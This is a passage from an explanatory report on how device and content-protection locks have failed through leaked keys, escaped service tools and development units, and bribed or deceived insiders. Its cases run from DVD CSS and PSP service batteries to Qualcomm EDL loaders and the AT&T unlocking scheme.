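The change took longer than Google had planned. RKP became an option in Android 12, and Bires expected it to become compulsory in Android 13. According to Google's current documentation, it was still optional in Android 15, and only phones that launch with Android 16 must use it exclusively. A-SIT Plus says it became compulsory in Android 15, but Google sets the rules, so its documentation is the better source.

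In February 2026 Google introduced a new root certificate for phones that use RKP. Since 10 April those phones have used only the new root. Bayton's *What is the key attestation root certificate change in 2026?*, a guide for organisations that manage Android phones, warned that services without the new certificate would reject most modern phones. Phones with factory keys cannot switch and will use the old root indefinitely, so services need to keep both.

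A copied factory key still works with services that accept the old root until Google revokes the key. But the new root lets a service tell whether a phone uses RKP and demand more evidence from phones that do not. A-SIT Plus considers it reasonable for services with high security needs to require RKP. That would shut out people with older phones, even though most of those phones' keys have probably never leaked. A-SIT Plus also objects to the assumption that every factory key is at risk, because many manufacturers encrypted their keyboxes properly.

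RKP prevents factories from losing private attestation keys because they no longer have any, but it does not repair flaws in the phone. Guardsquare describes phones, some using RKP, whose start-up code has a flaw that lets an unlocked phone report that it is locked. The secure hardware then signs a false statement with a genuine key. Short-lived certificates limit how long Google keeps supporting such a phone, but only once Google knows about the flaw.

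Google still relies on the manufacturer or chip maker to register the public key of each phone it certifies, so an insider who could add a false entry might obtain certificates for something that is not a phone. Guardsquare and A-SIT Plus mention no such case. A false entry would probably do less damage than a leaked batch key, since Google could block it without affecting any honest owner.

A service can depend less on manufacturers by pairing with one phone's hardware and later accepting attestations only from that hardware. GrapheneOS recommends this method, called pinning. A batch key copied from another phone would then not be enough to impersonate the paired phone. Pinning helps less at first contact, when the service has nothing to compare the phone with.

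### The Xing key

The film industry had faced the problem of careless licensees in the 1990s. DVDs use a protection scheme called the Content Scrambling System (CSS). Touretzky (2001), a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, described how it works in *Declaration of David S. Touretzky in Support of Motion for Summary Judgement*. He was giving evidence for a man whom the DVD industry's licensing body had sued over a decryption program.

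The studio encrypts each video file on a disc with a title key, and encrypts the title keys with a disk key. It then stores 409 copies of the disk key on the disc, each encrypted with a different player key. A licensed player has one or more of these player keys and uses one to decrypt the disk key, then the title keys, and finally the film. Any player key therefore opens every disc that includes a copy of the disk key encrypted with it.

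Software players had to hide their keys inside a program that customers could take apart, while hardware players kept theirs in a chip. In 1999 a group called Masters of Reverse Engineering found the key in XingDVD, a software player made by Xing, a RealNetworks subsidiary. According to The Register's *RealNetworks subsidiary's gaffe led to DVD crack* (1999), the group said that Xing had failed to protect the key, which all licensees were supposed to do. A program called DeCSS used the key to copy films to a hard drive without encryption.

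The scheme allowed studios to revoke a player's key. They stopped putting a copy of the disk key for Xing on new discs, so players that relied on the Xing key could not play new films. This also penalised customers who had bought the software and done nothing wrong. The Xing key could still open discs that had already been sold.

Revocation soon stopped mattering because the encryption was weak. On 8 November 1999 Frank Stevenson published *Cryptanalysis of Contents Scrambling System*, which showed that people hardly needed player keys. Touretzky says a computer of the time could work out a title key in less than a minute. Stevenson's methods could also recover all the player keys, and someone did so that year. As with the HDCP master key, a weak design let outsiders calculate keys that nobody had leaked.

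Xing's carelessness was a vendor error, even though the hackers still had to find the key in the program. DeCSS depended on that key, but the error did not decide the long-term failure of CSS, since later programs needed no player key. Stevenson's analysis appeared only weeks after DeCSS, so a more careful Xing might not have delayed the break by much. However, the interest DeCSS created may have encouraged people to examine the encryption.

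### The PlayReady SL3000 certificates

Microsoft's PlayReady protects streaming video at more than one security level. SL2000 relies on software and is approved for ordinary high-definition video. SL3000 uses a protected area of the device's hardware and is meant for premium films, including those in 4K. Microsoft requires a security review of SL3000 components before their makers distribute them. Either an outside laboratory or the component's own maker can carry out the review.

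In mid-2025 somebody published a list of SL2000 and SL3000 device certificates on GitHub, Microsoft's code-sharing site. A PlayReady device uses its certificate to show that it is licensed to receive films at a given security level. TorrentFreak's *PlayReady DRM Leak Triggers Microsoft Takedown and Amazon Account Suspensions* reported that pirates might be able to use the published material to decrypt high-resolution streams. The material must have included private keys for this to work, since a certificate alone would not let another machine pass as the device.

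In a takedown notice to GitHub, Microsoft said that the material belonged to PlayReady and let people pirate protected films. TorrentFreak took this as confirmation that the SL3000 certificates were genuine. GitHub removed the page and two copies of it.

The notice did not cover the SL2000 certificates, which were still online when TorrentFreak published its report at the end of July. Microsoft had already asked GitHub to remove three collections, at least two of them labelled as SL2000 material, in a notice dated 17 December 2024 (Microsoft, 2024). It is unclear why the company left out the SL2000 certificates in 2025. It may have judged that they no longer mattered, or it may have dealt with more valuable certificates first.

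Amazon, whose Prime Video service uses PlayReady, indefinitely suspended accounts that had used leaked certificates, according to TorrentFreak, which saw one of the suspension emails. Suspending accounts does not require the device maker's cooperation, and it spares honest owners of the same device. It works because a streaming service can identify which account requests a film, which DVD studios could not do. But a suspension does not recover films the user has already copied, and a pirate can open another account.

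The suspensions are evidence that people used the certificates, though TorrentFreak does not identify any 4K film decrypted with them. The certificates were certainly exposed, and people probably used them to break the video protection, but the break is less well documented.

Nobody has publicly identified the source of the keys. A manufacturer might have lost them, an insider might have taken them, or someone might have extracted them from devices. A Microsoft engineer posted PlayReady files by mistake in June 2024, according to a Security Explorations message reproduced by CXSecurity, but nothing connects those files with the certificates. Press reports called the 2025 incident a leak, but as with the PlayStation 5 keys, the word may refer only to the publication.

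### SIM keys taken in transit

Secrets can also leak on their way from a factory to a customer. A SIM card contains a secret key that the phone uses to prove its identity to the mobile network, although the card does not restrict its user the way a console's boot chain does. The network also uses this key to derive the keys that encrypt calls. The operator needs this key too, so the company that writes it into the card has to send a copy.

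*The Great SIM Heist* (Scahill and Begley, 2015) reported that American and British spies had broken into the network of Gemalto, the world's largest maker of SIM cards, and stolen encryption keys. Its evidence was a secret British document from 2010 that Edward Snowden had provided. The Register (2015) described how the spies searched the communications of people likely to handle the keys, and later automated the search. It also quoted an expert who warned that someone who had recorded an encrypted call could decrypt it months or years later after obtaining the key.

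Six days after the first report, Gemalto (2015) said the operation had probably happened but disputed its scale. The company had detected two sophisticated intrusions in June and July 2010. It said they had reached only its office networks, which did not store SIM keys, and could not have led to a massive theft. The spies had tried to intercept keys as they passed between suppliers and operators, and Gemalto said it had usually protected these transfers with a secure system.

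Critics doubted that Gemalto could know this. Ronald Prins, a co-founder of the Dutch security company Fox-IT, said in The Intercept's *Gemalto Doesn’t Know What It Doesn’t Know* (2015) that nobody could properly investigate such a complex network so quickly. Christopher Soghoian of the American Civil Liberties Union pointed out that Gemalto learned of the theft from journalists five years later. The absence of further intrusions in its records is weak evidence, because skilled spies would have tried to leave no trace.

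Gemalto's reading of the British document is more persuasive. The document attributed only 38 of 1,719 key exchanges, about 2%, to SIM suppliers. It also listed operators that had never bought cards from Gemalto, including a Somali company that had reportedly lost 300,000 keys. It said the method had failed against Pakistani networks, which according to Gemalto were using its secure transfer system. This suggests that Gemalto was not the main source of the stolen keys. The whole theft may still have been large, since other suppliers and the operators also held such keys.

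Gemalto also said that stolen keys would expose only 2G calls, because 3G and 4G had additional protection. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, replied that "No encryption mechanism stands up to key theft". Gemalto's claim could be true only if the spies had neither obtained the additional keys nor worked out the extra mechanisms, which Green thought unsafe to assume about two national intelligence agencies. Gemalto added that most of the 2G cards in the targeted countries were prepaid and lasted only three to six months, but their short life would not protect calls the spies had already recorded.

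The keys were stolen, which did not require a flaw in the cards. Deutsche Telekom responded by changing the encryption algorithms on the SIM cards it bought from Gemalto. Gemalto recommended encrypting keys both in storage and in transit. Google later stopped transferring attestation keys, but Gemalto could not do the same for SIM keys because the card and the operator must hold the same secret.

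## Repair tools, factory modes and development units that escaped

Vendors build ways around their own locks so that engineers can debug software and technicians can repair faulty devices. Chip factories also need a way in, because they test circuits before installing any software. Qualcomm, whose processors are in many Android phones, puts an emergency mode in its boot ROM for phones with a damaged bootloader, according to Aleph Research's *Qualcomm EDL Firehose Programmers Peek and Poke Primitives*. Because the mode is in ROM, it survives faulty updates, but Qualcomm also can't remove it with a later update.

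The damage from an escaped item depends mainly on whether it works on other devices. A service tool does, so one copy taken from a repair centre can affect every console or phone that accepts it. The owner of a development unit can run any program on it and watch how the vendor's software behaves, but the devices sold to the public stay locked.

### The PSP service battery

Sony's technicians used a special battery and a memory stick to revive PlayStation Portable (PSP) handheld consoles that no longer started. A PSP's boot ROM normally loads the next program from internal storage. PlayStation Dev Wiki's *JigKick Battery* explains that if the battery reported a particular serial number, the console entered service mode and the boot ROM loaded that program from the memory stick instead. Technicians could then reinstall the console's software or install an older version.

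On 22 August 2007 Team C+D released Pandora's Battery, a set of programs that gave an ordinary battery the special number and prepared a matching memory stick. Owners of the first PSP model could use it to replace any version of Sony's software with version 1.50, an early one that ran unofficial programs.

It is unclear how the team learned about service mode. Its release notes, copied into the forum thread *All PSP's can now be downgraded and unbricked* (2007), compare the new pair with "the famous jigkick combination", so people outside Sony already knew about the official tool. HITB's *Bricked PSP?* (2009) reports that hackers had reverse-engineered the technicians' battery. The web page *Origin of the Pandora Battery* claims, without a source, that a Sony technician left one of these batteries behind after a repair. This is possible, but it reads more like a legend that grew up around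 the release.

A copied battery alone would not have been enough. PlayStation Dev Wiki's *Pandora* notes that the program on the memory stick also had to pass the boot ROM's cryptographic check. Sony's technicians had a program that passed, and Team C+D wrote its own. XtremePS3's *Pandora's Battery* (2007) noted that Team C+D's release contained no copyrighted Sony material.

The team got its program accepted by exploiting two flaws. The PSP checked each block of start-up code against a value calculated from a secret key. According to *A look at the TA-88v3 IPL Hash* (2011), the team used a timing attack, which uses small differences in how long a device takes to reject wrong guesses to help find the right one. This made it practical to forge a valid check value for a very short piece of data. The second flaw was that the boot ROM then ran code from a part of the block that the check hadn't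 covered.

The break was therefore a technical attack. A stray service battery may have shown the team where to look, but the console would have rejected the team's program without the two flaws. In *Playstation Portable Cracking*, team member TyRaNiD (2007) blamed "systematic failures in Sony's hardware, software and business practices" and announced details of how the group had defeated the PSP's security.

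Other companies soon sold products that used the method. Datel, a console accessory maker, offered a device that converted a PSP battery into a service battery and back in seconds.

Because the flaws were in the boot ROM, Sony could not repair consoles it had already sold. It changed new ones instead, and PlayStation Dev Wiki records the results:

| Sony's change | What it stopped | What happened next |
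|---|---|---|
| New batteries (first reported in September 2007) and revised PSP-2000s blocked changes to a battery's serial number | Converting a battery with software alone | Batteries that people had already converted still worked |
| A revised processor, reported in July 2008 | The existing Pandora start-up code | New installation software got round it |
| Another revision some weeks later, with an extra check on start-up code | All the forged start-up code | Hackers had still not worked out the check in July 2011 |
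| A challenge that the service tool had to answer, from the PSP-3000 onwards | Batteries with nothing but the special number | Hackers answered it on some PSP-3000s in January 2021 and had opened service mode on every model by August 2023 |

The extra check also stopped owners from going back to software older than version 4.00, because the older start-up code lacked the additional data the new processors required.

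The challenge took the longest to break. According to *PSP Release* (2021), Datel advertised a battery for all PSPs but never released it. The announcement may have helped Sony, which responded by making the challenge harder to work out on later PSP-3000s, according to PlayStation Dev Wiki. Baryon Sweeper, a program that lets a PC imitate Sony's service hardware, finally answered the challenge. By then the PSP was long out of production, so the break mattered mostly to people repairing old consoles.

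### The PlayStation 3 dongle and PSJailbreak

Sony's service centres used a USB dongle to put the PlayStation 3 into a mode where it ran signed repair software from a USB stick. In August 2010 another USB device, PSJailbreak, appeared, priced at about $130. It let owners play games they had copied to the hard drive.

Engadget's *PSJailbreak is real, is sold out* (2010) reported a theory from Digital Foundry, a group that analyses games hardware, that PSJailbreak's makers had probably reverse-engineered Sony's own tools for testing and recovering consoles. In MCV's *Fears grow over PS Jailbreak*, a retailer said instead that the device made a PlayStation 3 identify itself as a development unit. Both ideas were reasonable at the time, because pictures of PSJailbreak in use showed menus that normally appeared only on developers' consoles.

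PSJailbreak partly imitated Sony's dongle. In *PSJailbreak Exploit Payload Reverse Engineering*, a hacker called phire studied recordings of the USB traffic from an early sample. The device acted during the few seconds at start-up when the console checked for the dongle, and one of its parts used the dongle's identification numbers.

PSJailbreak could not prove that it was a service dongle. The console sent a 64-byte challenge, and a genuine dongle would use a secret key to calculate the right answer. PSJailbreak always sent back the same 64 bytes, so the check failed.

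It took control through a bug in the console's USB software instead. PSJailbreak emulated a hub with several devices attached, one of which reported a different length for its description the second time the console requested it. This caused the console to overwrite memory it should not have changed, and as a result it ran PSJailbreak's code. phire had to guess at some of the details. Members of the hacking group fail0verflow gave a fuller account in December 2010 (Bushing, Sven and colleagues, *Console Hacking 2010, PS3 Epic Fail*). They disagreed with phire about exactly what was overwritten, but attributed the overwrite to the same false length.

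Another hacker, Mathieulh, found that PSJailbreak's code switched on the developer menus once it had control. In GamesIndustry.biz's *Tech Focus*, Digital Foundry later described the device as an exploit in the USB interface and said Sony had closed the hole within weeks.

The claim that PSJailbreak copied the service dongle was therefore wrong on the main point. PSJailbreak's makers knew the dongle's identification numbers, so they may have examined a genuine one, but they could also have found the numbers in the console's software. When someone at the December talk asked where PSJailbreak had come from, Bushing said the group had no proof of anything.

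Hackers later copied the dongle. The dongle and the console shared the key used for the challenge, so people who had broken into a PlayStation 3 could extract it from the console. Imitating the dongle was a separate method from the PSJailbreak exploit. The program *PS3Jig* made a PSP act as the service dongle, but its developer said that a PSP could not run the exploit.

A copied dongle only opened service mode, and the console would still run only signed software. According to Bushing and colleagues, a signed Sony service program had leaked that could reinstall the console's system software without checking whether the new copy was older than the existing one. The speakers did not explain how it had leaked. Owners who had installed Sony's fix for the USB bug could use the program to return to a version that still had the bug, then use PSJailbreak again.

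This method of returning to older firmware depended on the leaked program, because outsiders could not yet sign a replacement. That changed when fail0verflow revealed the flaw in Sony's signatures in the same talk. The original break did not rely on the program, since PSJailbreak already worked before Sony's fix gave people a reason to go back.

### Qualcomm's factory loaders

Qualcomm's emergency mode accepts a loader, a small program that a computer sends to the phone over USB. Qualcomm calls this loader a "programmer". The phone's manufacturer signs the loader, and the boot ROM checks the signature before running the loader in place of the usual second bootloader. The loader then takes commands from the computer, for example to write new software to the phone's storage.

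Loaders were easy to find by January 2018. In *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (1)*, Hay and Hadad (2018) of the security group Aleph Research listed loaders they had obtained for 33 phone models, 18 of them from Xiaomi. They had tested loaders for ten of the models. Guides to reviving dead phones relied on the same files. Quarkslab, a French security company, also found that signed loaders for some older phones were available online.

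Hay and Hadad didn't know why so many loaders were public. Their best guess was that the loaders often leaked from manufacturers' repair labs, but some manufacturers, including Xiaomi, had posted them on their own official forums. XDA Developers likewise reported that OnePlus and Xiaomi had released such tools, while Nokia's had leaked. A manufacturer that publishes a loader so that customers can repair their phones hasn't leaked it, but may have made an error by signing a tool with more power than customers need.

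In *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (2)*, Hay and Hadad explain that someone with access to a loader can read and write any section of a phone's storage, although some of the data may be encrypted. The boot chain should still reject an altered operating system, but on the Xiaomi Note 5A the researchers unlocked the bootloader by changing storage alone. They could then install a boot image that Xiaomi had not approved.

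Some loaders could also read and change the phone's working memory while it was running. According to *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (3)*, Qualcomm told the researchers, Hay and Hadad, that phone manufacturers had added these commands as customisations. Hay and Hadad noticed that different loaders handled the commands with the same code, and guessed that manufacturers had left a setting switched on when building the loaders. If they were right, Qualcomm had supplied the dangerous feature and manufacturers had failed to remove it.

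The memory commands let the researchers run their own code at the processor's highest privilege level on some phones. They used this access to copy several Qualcomm chips' boot ROMs, which outsiders normally cannot read. *Exploiting Qualcomm EDL Programmers (5)* describes a complete bypass of the Nokia 6's boot checks, including those on the protected part of the processor that handles secrets. Hay and Hadad expected the bypass to work on the Nokia 5 too but had not tried it.

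An escaped loader could also bring back an old flaw. A publicly available loader for the Nexus 6 could install an earlier version of the phone's bootloader that had a known vulnerability. *Google Nexus 6 & 6P EDL triggering through ADB* describes how Aleph Research used this to gain full control of Android. The leaked PlayStation 3 service program had been useful for the same reason, since it could also install old software with flaws the vendor had since fixed.

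The attacks usually required physical access to the phone, as XDA Developers stressed. Hay and Hadad were more worried because some phones entered the emergency mode after a software command or when connected to a specially wired cable, so a malicious public charger could have started an attack. Google blocked one such command on its Nexus phones in December 2017, and other manufacturers were starting to block similar ones on locked phones.

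Those fixes made the mode harder to reach, but the boot ROM still accepted the loaders. On many phones, a person who opened the case could still start the mode by connecting contacts on the circuit board.

The attacks on the Nokia 6 and the Xiaomi Note 5A both defeated the lock, through different combinations of causes. The Nokia 6 attack required a leaked loader, but the researchers also needed the excessive memory commands and considerable skill. The Xiaomi attack depended less on a failure of secrecy, because Xiaomi gave out loaders itself.

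### Dev-fused iPhones

In 2019 the technology news site Motherboard reported that "dev-fused" iPhones had escaped from Apple's production chain, and that middlemen were selling them to hackers and security researchers for thousands of dollars each. Apple made these phones for its own engineers. Their fuses mark them as development devices, and many of the protections on an ordinary iPhone are turned off.

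Development iPhones were valuable because people could read the code on them. The Secure Enclave Processor, which is separate from the iPhone's main processor, protects the keys that encrypt the owner's data. On a retail phone, its software is hard to get at even for someone who has taken over the main operating system. A researcher with a development phone can use the phone's debugging features to copy the software out and study it.

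Motherboard began investigating because three well-known iPhone hackers, Mathew Solnik, David Wang and Tarjei Mandt, had examined the Secure Enclave's software and Solnik would not explain how. Its sources said that the three had obtained dev-fused phones. According to Sophos, Solnik replied that the account was based only on rumour. He was disputing the quality of the evidence more than the facts, but other people's recollections do not prove how this team worked. Researchers could plausibly use development phones for this kind of work even if Motherboard was wrong about the three men.

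To unlock an ordinary iPhone, a researcher who had read the software still had to find a bug in it and write an attack that worked with all the phone's protections on. A development phone can also help with writing the attack, because engineers can see what went wrong when an attempt fails. It therefore saves time on a technical attack, much as a copy of the source code would.

Apple's start-up source code leaked separately, through a person with access to it. The code shows how the program works, and a development phone lets researchers watch it run, so someone with both would have a considerable advantage.

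### Stolen and counterfeit Xbox kits

The best-documented theft of development units involved Microsoft's Xbox One. In 2014 the US government charged four members of an international hacking group with stealing software and data worth more than $100 million. Linshi (2014) reported that the alleged thefts occurred between January 2011 and March 2014. The victims also included the games companies Epic Games and Valve, and the group took software that the US Army used to train helicopter pilots.

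A grand jury approved the 18-count indictment in April 2014, but it stayed sealed until 30 September, according to *DOJ Busts Hackers Who Targeted Microsoft Xbox* (Hernandez, 2014). Two of the four defendants had pleaded guilty by then, Kotaku reported. The Department of Justice later announced a third guilty plea, from a 20-year-old who had tried to flee to Canada that June.

Windows Central's *Hackers charged with stealing Xbox One development kits from Microsoft* says that two of the hackers allegedly conspired with two thieves to take development kits from a secure building at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond. Members of the group also allegedly built a counterfeit Xbox One kit before the console went on sale and sold it on eBay for $5,000. Stolen designs can thus lead to new hardware that the vendor has no record of making.

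None of these accounts connects the kits with a break of the retail Xbox One. The stolen kits were valuable before the launch because they revealed an unreleased product, and that value would have disappeared once the console went on sale. Somebody may have later used a kit to look for flaws without saying so. The prosecution concerned theft and copyright, so prosecutors did not need to show that any lock had failed.

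Neither the iPhones nor the Xbox kits are known to have broken a lock by themselves. The Qualcomm loaders did much more to break locks, because manufacturers had signed them for consumer phones. The PlayStation 3 service program was also more useful to outsiders than a developer's console would have been, since every owner could run a copy on their own machine.

### Design choices that limit the damage

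A vendor can stop development software from running on ordinary devices by signing it with a separate key that those devices do not accept. If the development key leaks, the owner of a development unit may gain more control over that unit, but ordinary devices will still reject software signed with it. The PC makers in the PKfail case lost this protection by leaving a test key in products they sold.

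PSP start-up code carried a flag marking it for either a retail console or a development kit, but the PSP used the same secret key to check both kinds. Hackers obtained that key after breaking into the PlayStation 3, and in 2018 Mathieulh released correctly encrypted start-up blocks with each flag, according to PlayStation Dev Wiki. The flag separated the two less securely than different keys would have, because extracting one key was enough to get past the distinction.

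Separate encryption keys also help by preventing a development unit from decrypting files meant for ordinary devices. But they do not keep a program secret if the vendor also puts a readable copy of it on the development unit. Apple's engineers had to run Secure Enclave software on their test phones to find its bugs, so anyone who obtained such a phone could do the same. A vendor could leave the most sensitive code off most units, but then fewer engineers could test it.

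Service tools need a different safeguard because they have to work on devices that customers own. The vendor can tie each unlock to one device. The broken phone sends its identity and a fresh random number to the vendor's server, which returns a signed permission that no other phone will accept. The random number stops anyone from reusing the permission later. Apple does something similar when it signs an iOS installation for a particular iPhone.

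The Qualcomm loaders and the PlayStation 3 dongle did not have this limit. A loader worked on every phone of its model, and possibly more widely. Hay and Hadad's list gives identical fingerprints for the OnePlus X and Xiaomi Mi 3 loaders, so either phones from two competing companies accepted the same signed file, or one entry is a mistake. The researchers had tested the loader only on the OnePlus. The dongle's shared key made matters worse, because any hacked console could supply the secret needed to imitate Sony's tool. If the dongle had used a signature instead, the console would have needed only the public key.

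Tying each unlock to one device creates problems for owners and repairers. An independent repair shop needs the vendor's permission for every job, and a device may become impossible to repair once the vendor turns off its server. Xiaomi had published general loaders, so its customers could revive their phones without asking anyone, but the loaders also helped people who wanted to get round the lock.

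A chip can also erase its secrets, or permanently block access to them, before it enables debugging. An opened unit then cannot decrypt protected films, read the previous owner's data or sign an attestation that it is still locked. The hardware has to erase or block the secrets before any debugging program starts, because if the loader is responsible for this step, a manufacturer can sign one that leaves it out.

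Vendors have reasons not to erase everything. An engineer investigating why a phone fails to decrypt a film needs a phone with some working keys, so the vendor may have to supply special test keys that real services reject. Erasure also makes faults in customers' devices harder to investigate, because opening the device destroys some of the evidence.

A vendor can switch off a factory mode before selling the device. Hay and Hadad's reconstruction of one Qualcomm boot ROM includes a fuse that apparently makes the ROM ignore the contacts used to start its emergency mode. The fuse was evidently not set on the phones where they used those contacts. Setting it would have blocked that way into the mode, but the boot ROM also entered emergency mode when the normal bootloader failed its checks, which is when a repair technician would need it.

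## Employees, contractors and others with access

A vendor can disable a factory mode by blowing a fuse, but some employees need to lift restrictions for their jobs, and others need to read the lock's design. Some have sold their access or copied the design, and outsiders have tricked other employees into giving them access.

### Carrier locks on phones

The best figures come from mobile networks. American networks sold many phones at a discount or on instalments and recovered the money through monthly payments. They locked the phones to their own service to keep customers until they had paid. According to GeekWire, US rules required a network to provide an unlock code once the customer had paid off the contract. Someone who unlocked a phone early could switch networks and stop paying, or sell the phone for more.

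The phone enforces this lock, but the network's staff and computers determine which phones get unlocked. eWeek reported that AT&T's customer service workers used an internal program called Torch to unlock phones at customers' request under certain conditions. The phone cannot check whether the customer met those conditions, so anyone who controls an employee's account can unlock phones without finding a flaw in them. This arrangement also lets the network tighten its rules without changing phones it has already sold.

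### The AT&T bribes

In the summer of 2012 Muhammad Fahd, a citizen of Pakistan and Grenada, used a false name on Facebook to contact an employee at AT&T's call centre in Bothell, Washington. He offered the employee large sums to secretly unlock phones and asked the employee to recruit colleagues. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Fraudster Sentenced to Prison for Long Running Phone Unlocking Scheme*, the recruits set up fake businesses and wrote a false invoice for every payment to make the bribes look like ordinary income.

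At first Fahd sent the employees lists of phones' identity numbers, and they unlocked the phones themselves. In spring 2013 AT&T introduced a new unlocking system that made this harder. Some of the recruits also left or lost their jobs, according to The Record's *Man who bribed AT&T employees to install malware on the company's network*. Fahd then hired a programmer to write malware, which the remaining recruits installed on AT&T's computers.

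The first version of the software collected employees' passwords and information about the network. The programmer used these to build a later version that let Fahd unlock phones from outside the company. The indictment, quoted in WJCT's *Man Accused Of Bribing AT&T Employees In Conspiracy To Unlock Millions Of*, describes automated requests that carried valid employee credentials. AT&T's system could check that the credentials were genuine, but not that an employee was making the request.

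AT&T's staff received more than $1 million in all. One insider got $428,500 over five years, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Leader of Conspiracy to Illegally Unlock Cell Phones for Profit Extradited*. Others earned much less. AT&T claimed in a 2015 lawsuit that one former employee had received $10,500 and had offered a colleague $2,000 every two weeks to install the program and let it run. The website Swift Unlocks sold the unlocks to the public for $10 to $50 each.

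AT&T's investigators counted 1,900,033 unlocked phones. The company put its loss at about $201.5 million, the amount that customers with these phones had failed to pay. That is roughly $106 a phone, compared with little more than 50 cents a phone in bribes. Some of those customers might have stopped paying anyway, but the judge relied on AT&T's figures and ordered Fahd to repay $200.6 million. Courts in related cases ordered bribed employees to pay the rest.

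AT&T became suspicious when its engineers noticed an unusually large number of unlocks from Bothell. It found the malware around October 2013, but the scheme continued and, according to the indictment, ran from 2012 to 2017. In its lawsuit, AT&T said Swift Unlocks had obtained "hundreds of thousands" of codes before the discovery. If that count was complete, the group unlocked more than 900,000 phones afterwards. The count may have been only an early estimate, but the judge, Robert Lasnik, also said Fahd had continued after learning of the criminal investigation.

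Hong Kong authorities arrested Fahd in February 2018 at the request of the United States. He pleaded guilty in September 2020 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud, and Lasnik sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 2021.

### The T-Mobile credentials

Argishti Khudaverdyan ran a similar business mainly by deceiving employees. Khudaverdyan co-owned a T-Mobile shop in Los Angeles for the first half of 2017. T-Mobile ended the contract that June because of suspicious computer activity and a connection with unauthorised unlocking, according to the US tax agency's statement *Former mobile phone store owner sentenced to 10 years in federal prison* (IRS, 2022). But the fraud ran from August 2014 to June 2019, so it did not depend on the shop.

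Khudaverdyan sent employees emails that looked like T-Mobile's own and recorded the passwords they entered. ITPro's *T-Mobile ‘social engineer’ store owner ran $25 million black market operation* reports that people in overseas call centres helped obtain credentials, which Khudaverdyan used to target more senior staff. He then called T-Mobile's help desk, pretended to be the targeted employee and had the password reset. The group stole the credentials of more than 50 employees across the country.

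The group used these accounts to unlock hundreds of thousands of phones, including some on AT&T, Sprint and other networks. It also unblocked phones that networks had barred because their owners had reported them lost or stolen. Khudaverdyan falsely advertised the unlocks as "official". T-Mobile had not approved them, but its own systems had carried them out, so a buyer could not have told from the phone that they were unauthorized.

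Khudaverdyan made more than $25 million and spent some of it on property. A jury convicted him of 14 felonies in August 2022. That December a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to repay about $28.5 million.

Both cases were leaks because the permission to unlock came from inside the networks, through insiders in one case and theft in the other. Both also broke locks on a large scale, although nobody had to attack a phone.

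### Lapsus$ and the market for access

Lapsus$, the group that stole Nvidia's source code in 2022, openly advertised for insiders. Microsoft reported that March that the group had paid employees, suppliers and business partners of its targets for passwords and for approving sign-ins. Many companies require this approval in addition to a password, often through a tap on the employee's phone, so that a stolen password is not enough to sign in, but an employee who sells both defeats the protection.

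Recruiting suppliers' staff gives attackers more people to approach, including some the target has never hired or vetted. Lapsus$ could also get in without paying anyone. Its other methods, according to a Microsoft list quoted by Krebs on Security (2022), included deceiving people over the phone and taking over their phone numbers to receive their security codes. Allison Nixon of the security company Unit 221B, who had followed some members since before they formed the group, said these tricks were not new.

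Microsoft's account is good evidence that Lapsus$ bought access, but it does not establish how the group entered Nvidia. The intruder took Nvidia employees' credentials, which is equally consistent with bribery, deception or theft.

### DirecTV's documents at the copying service

An outside worker can also come across a lock's design by chance. Igor Serebryany, a 19-year-old student, worked for a copying service hired by lawyers for DirecTV, an American satellite television company. DirecTV gave its subscribers an access card with a chip that their receivers needed to show its channels. Hackers had broken all three earlier generations of the card, and DirecTV had spent more than $25 million developing the fourth, Period 4.

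In August 2002 DirecTV gave its law firm, Jones Day, secret documents about the new card for a lawsuit against NDS, the company that supplied its card technology. DirecTV had kept some of this information only in encrypted form on hard drives at its own premises. In September Serebryany took design notes and correspondence between DirecTV and NDS about the card's security, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Los Angeles Man Indicted For Theft of Trade Secrets* (2003).

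CBS News reported that Serebryany admitted stealing digital copies of hundreds of documents. The documents appeared on hackers' websites, and the FBI arrested him in January 2003. He pleaded guilty that April and received five years' probation, including six months of home detention. The U.S. Department of Justice's *L.A. Man Sentenced for Stealing Trade Secrets Pertaining to 'Smart Card' Technology* (2003) adds that he had to pay $146,085 to DirecTV and the law firm. Prosecutors gave no motive when they announced the indictment or the sentence.

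The court announcements don't indicate that anyone used the exposed documents to break the card. In September 2003, a year after the theft, the Justice Department still described only the three earlier generations as compromised. This is weak evidence that the card was still secure, because the department had used the same wording in January, but prosecutors would have had reason to mention a break.

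The failure began when DirecTV had to show its lawyers the documents to pursue the case, and the lawyers needed somebody to copy them. Each step exposed the secrets to people who had no part in designing or making the card.

### The accusations against NDS

NDS was accused of helping pirates attack its competitors' cards. Canal+, a French television group that also made smart cards, sued NDS in 2002. It claimed that NDS had cracked its card's code and published it online, and that pirates had used the code to make counterfeit cards. Canal+ put the damage at more than $1 billion. NDS called the claims "outrageous and baseless", according to Next TV's *Canal Plus*.

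EchoStar, the company behind the Dish Network satellite service, sued NDS the following year. It claimed that NDS was responsible for a posting in December 2000 that had compromised EchoStar's access cards. EchoStar had replaced more than 9 million cards, at a cost of over $94 million. At the trial it alleged that an NDS employee, Christopher Tarnovsky, had written online as "Nipper". According to Next TV's *Jury Mulls Value of Satellite Pirates’ Booty*, NDS replied that hackers had been discussing weaknesses in Dish's system since 1998 and that EchoStar wanted someone else to pay for its new cards.

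In May 2008 the jury rejected EchoStar's main claim. It found NDS liable only for a test in November 2000, in which Tarnovsky tried out a piracy method by receiving EchoStar's signal without permission. Damages and restitution came to $1,922.01, according to the figures in the *Amended Final Judgment* of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California. EchoStar had asked for as much as $1 billion in statutory damages alone.

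Early reports were misleading because they followed Dish's announcement that it had won. Satellite Today's *U.S. District Court Rules For Dish In Conditional Access Suit* (2008) was one of them, though it mentioned that the award was only $1,500. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit later decided in *EchoStar Satellite Corporation v. NDS Group PLC* (2010) that NDS was the real winner. It concluded that the jury must have rejected the claim about the posting, and awarded NDS $17.9 million for its legal fees.

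In the *Permanent Injunction* issued in October 2008, trial judge David Carter of the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California wrote that both of the country's main satellite companies appeared to have behaved unlawfully through their security suppliers. Both sides had admitted receiving a competitor's signal to test pirate equipment, and said the practice was common in the industry.

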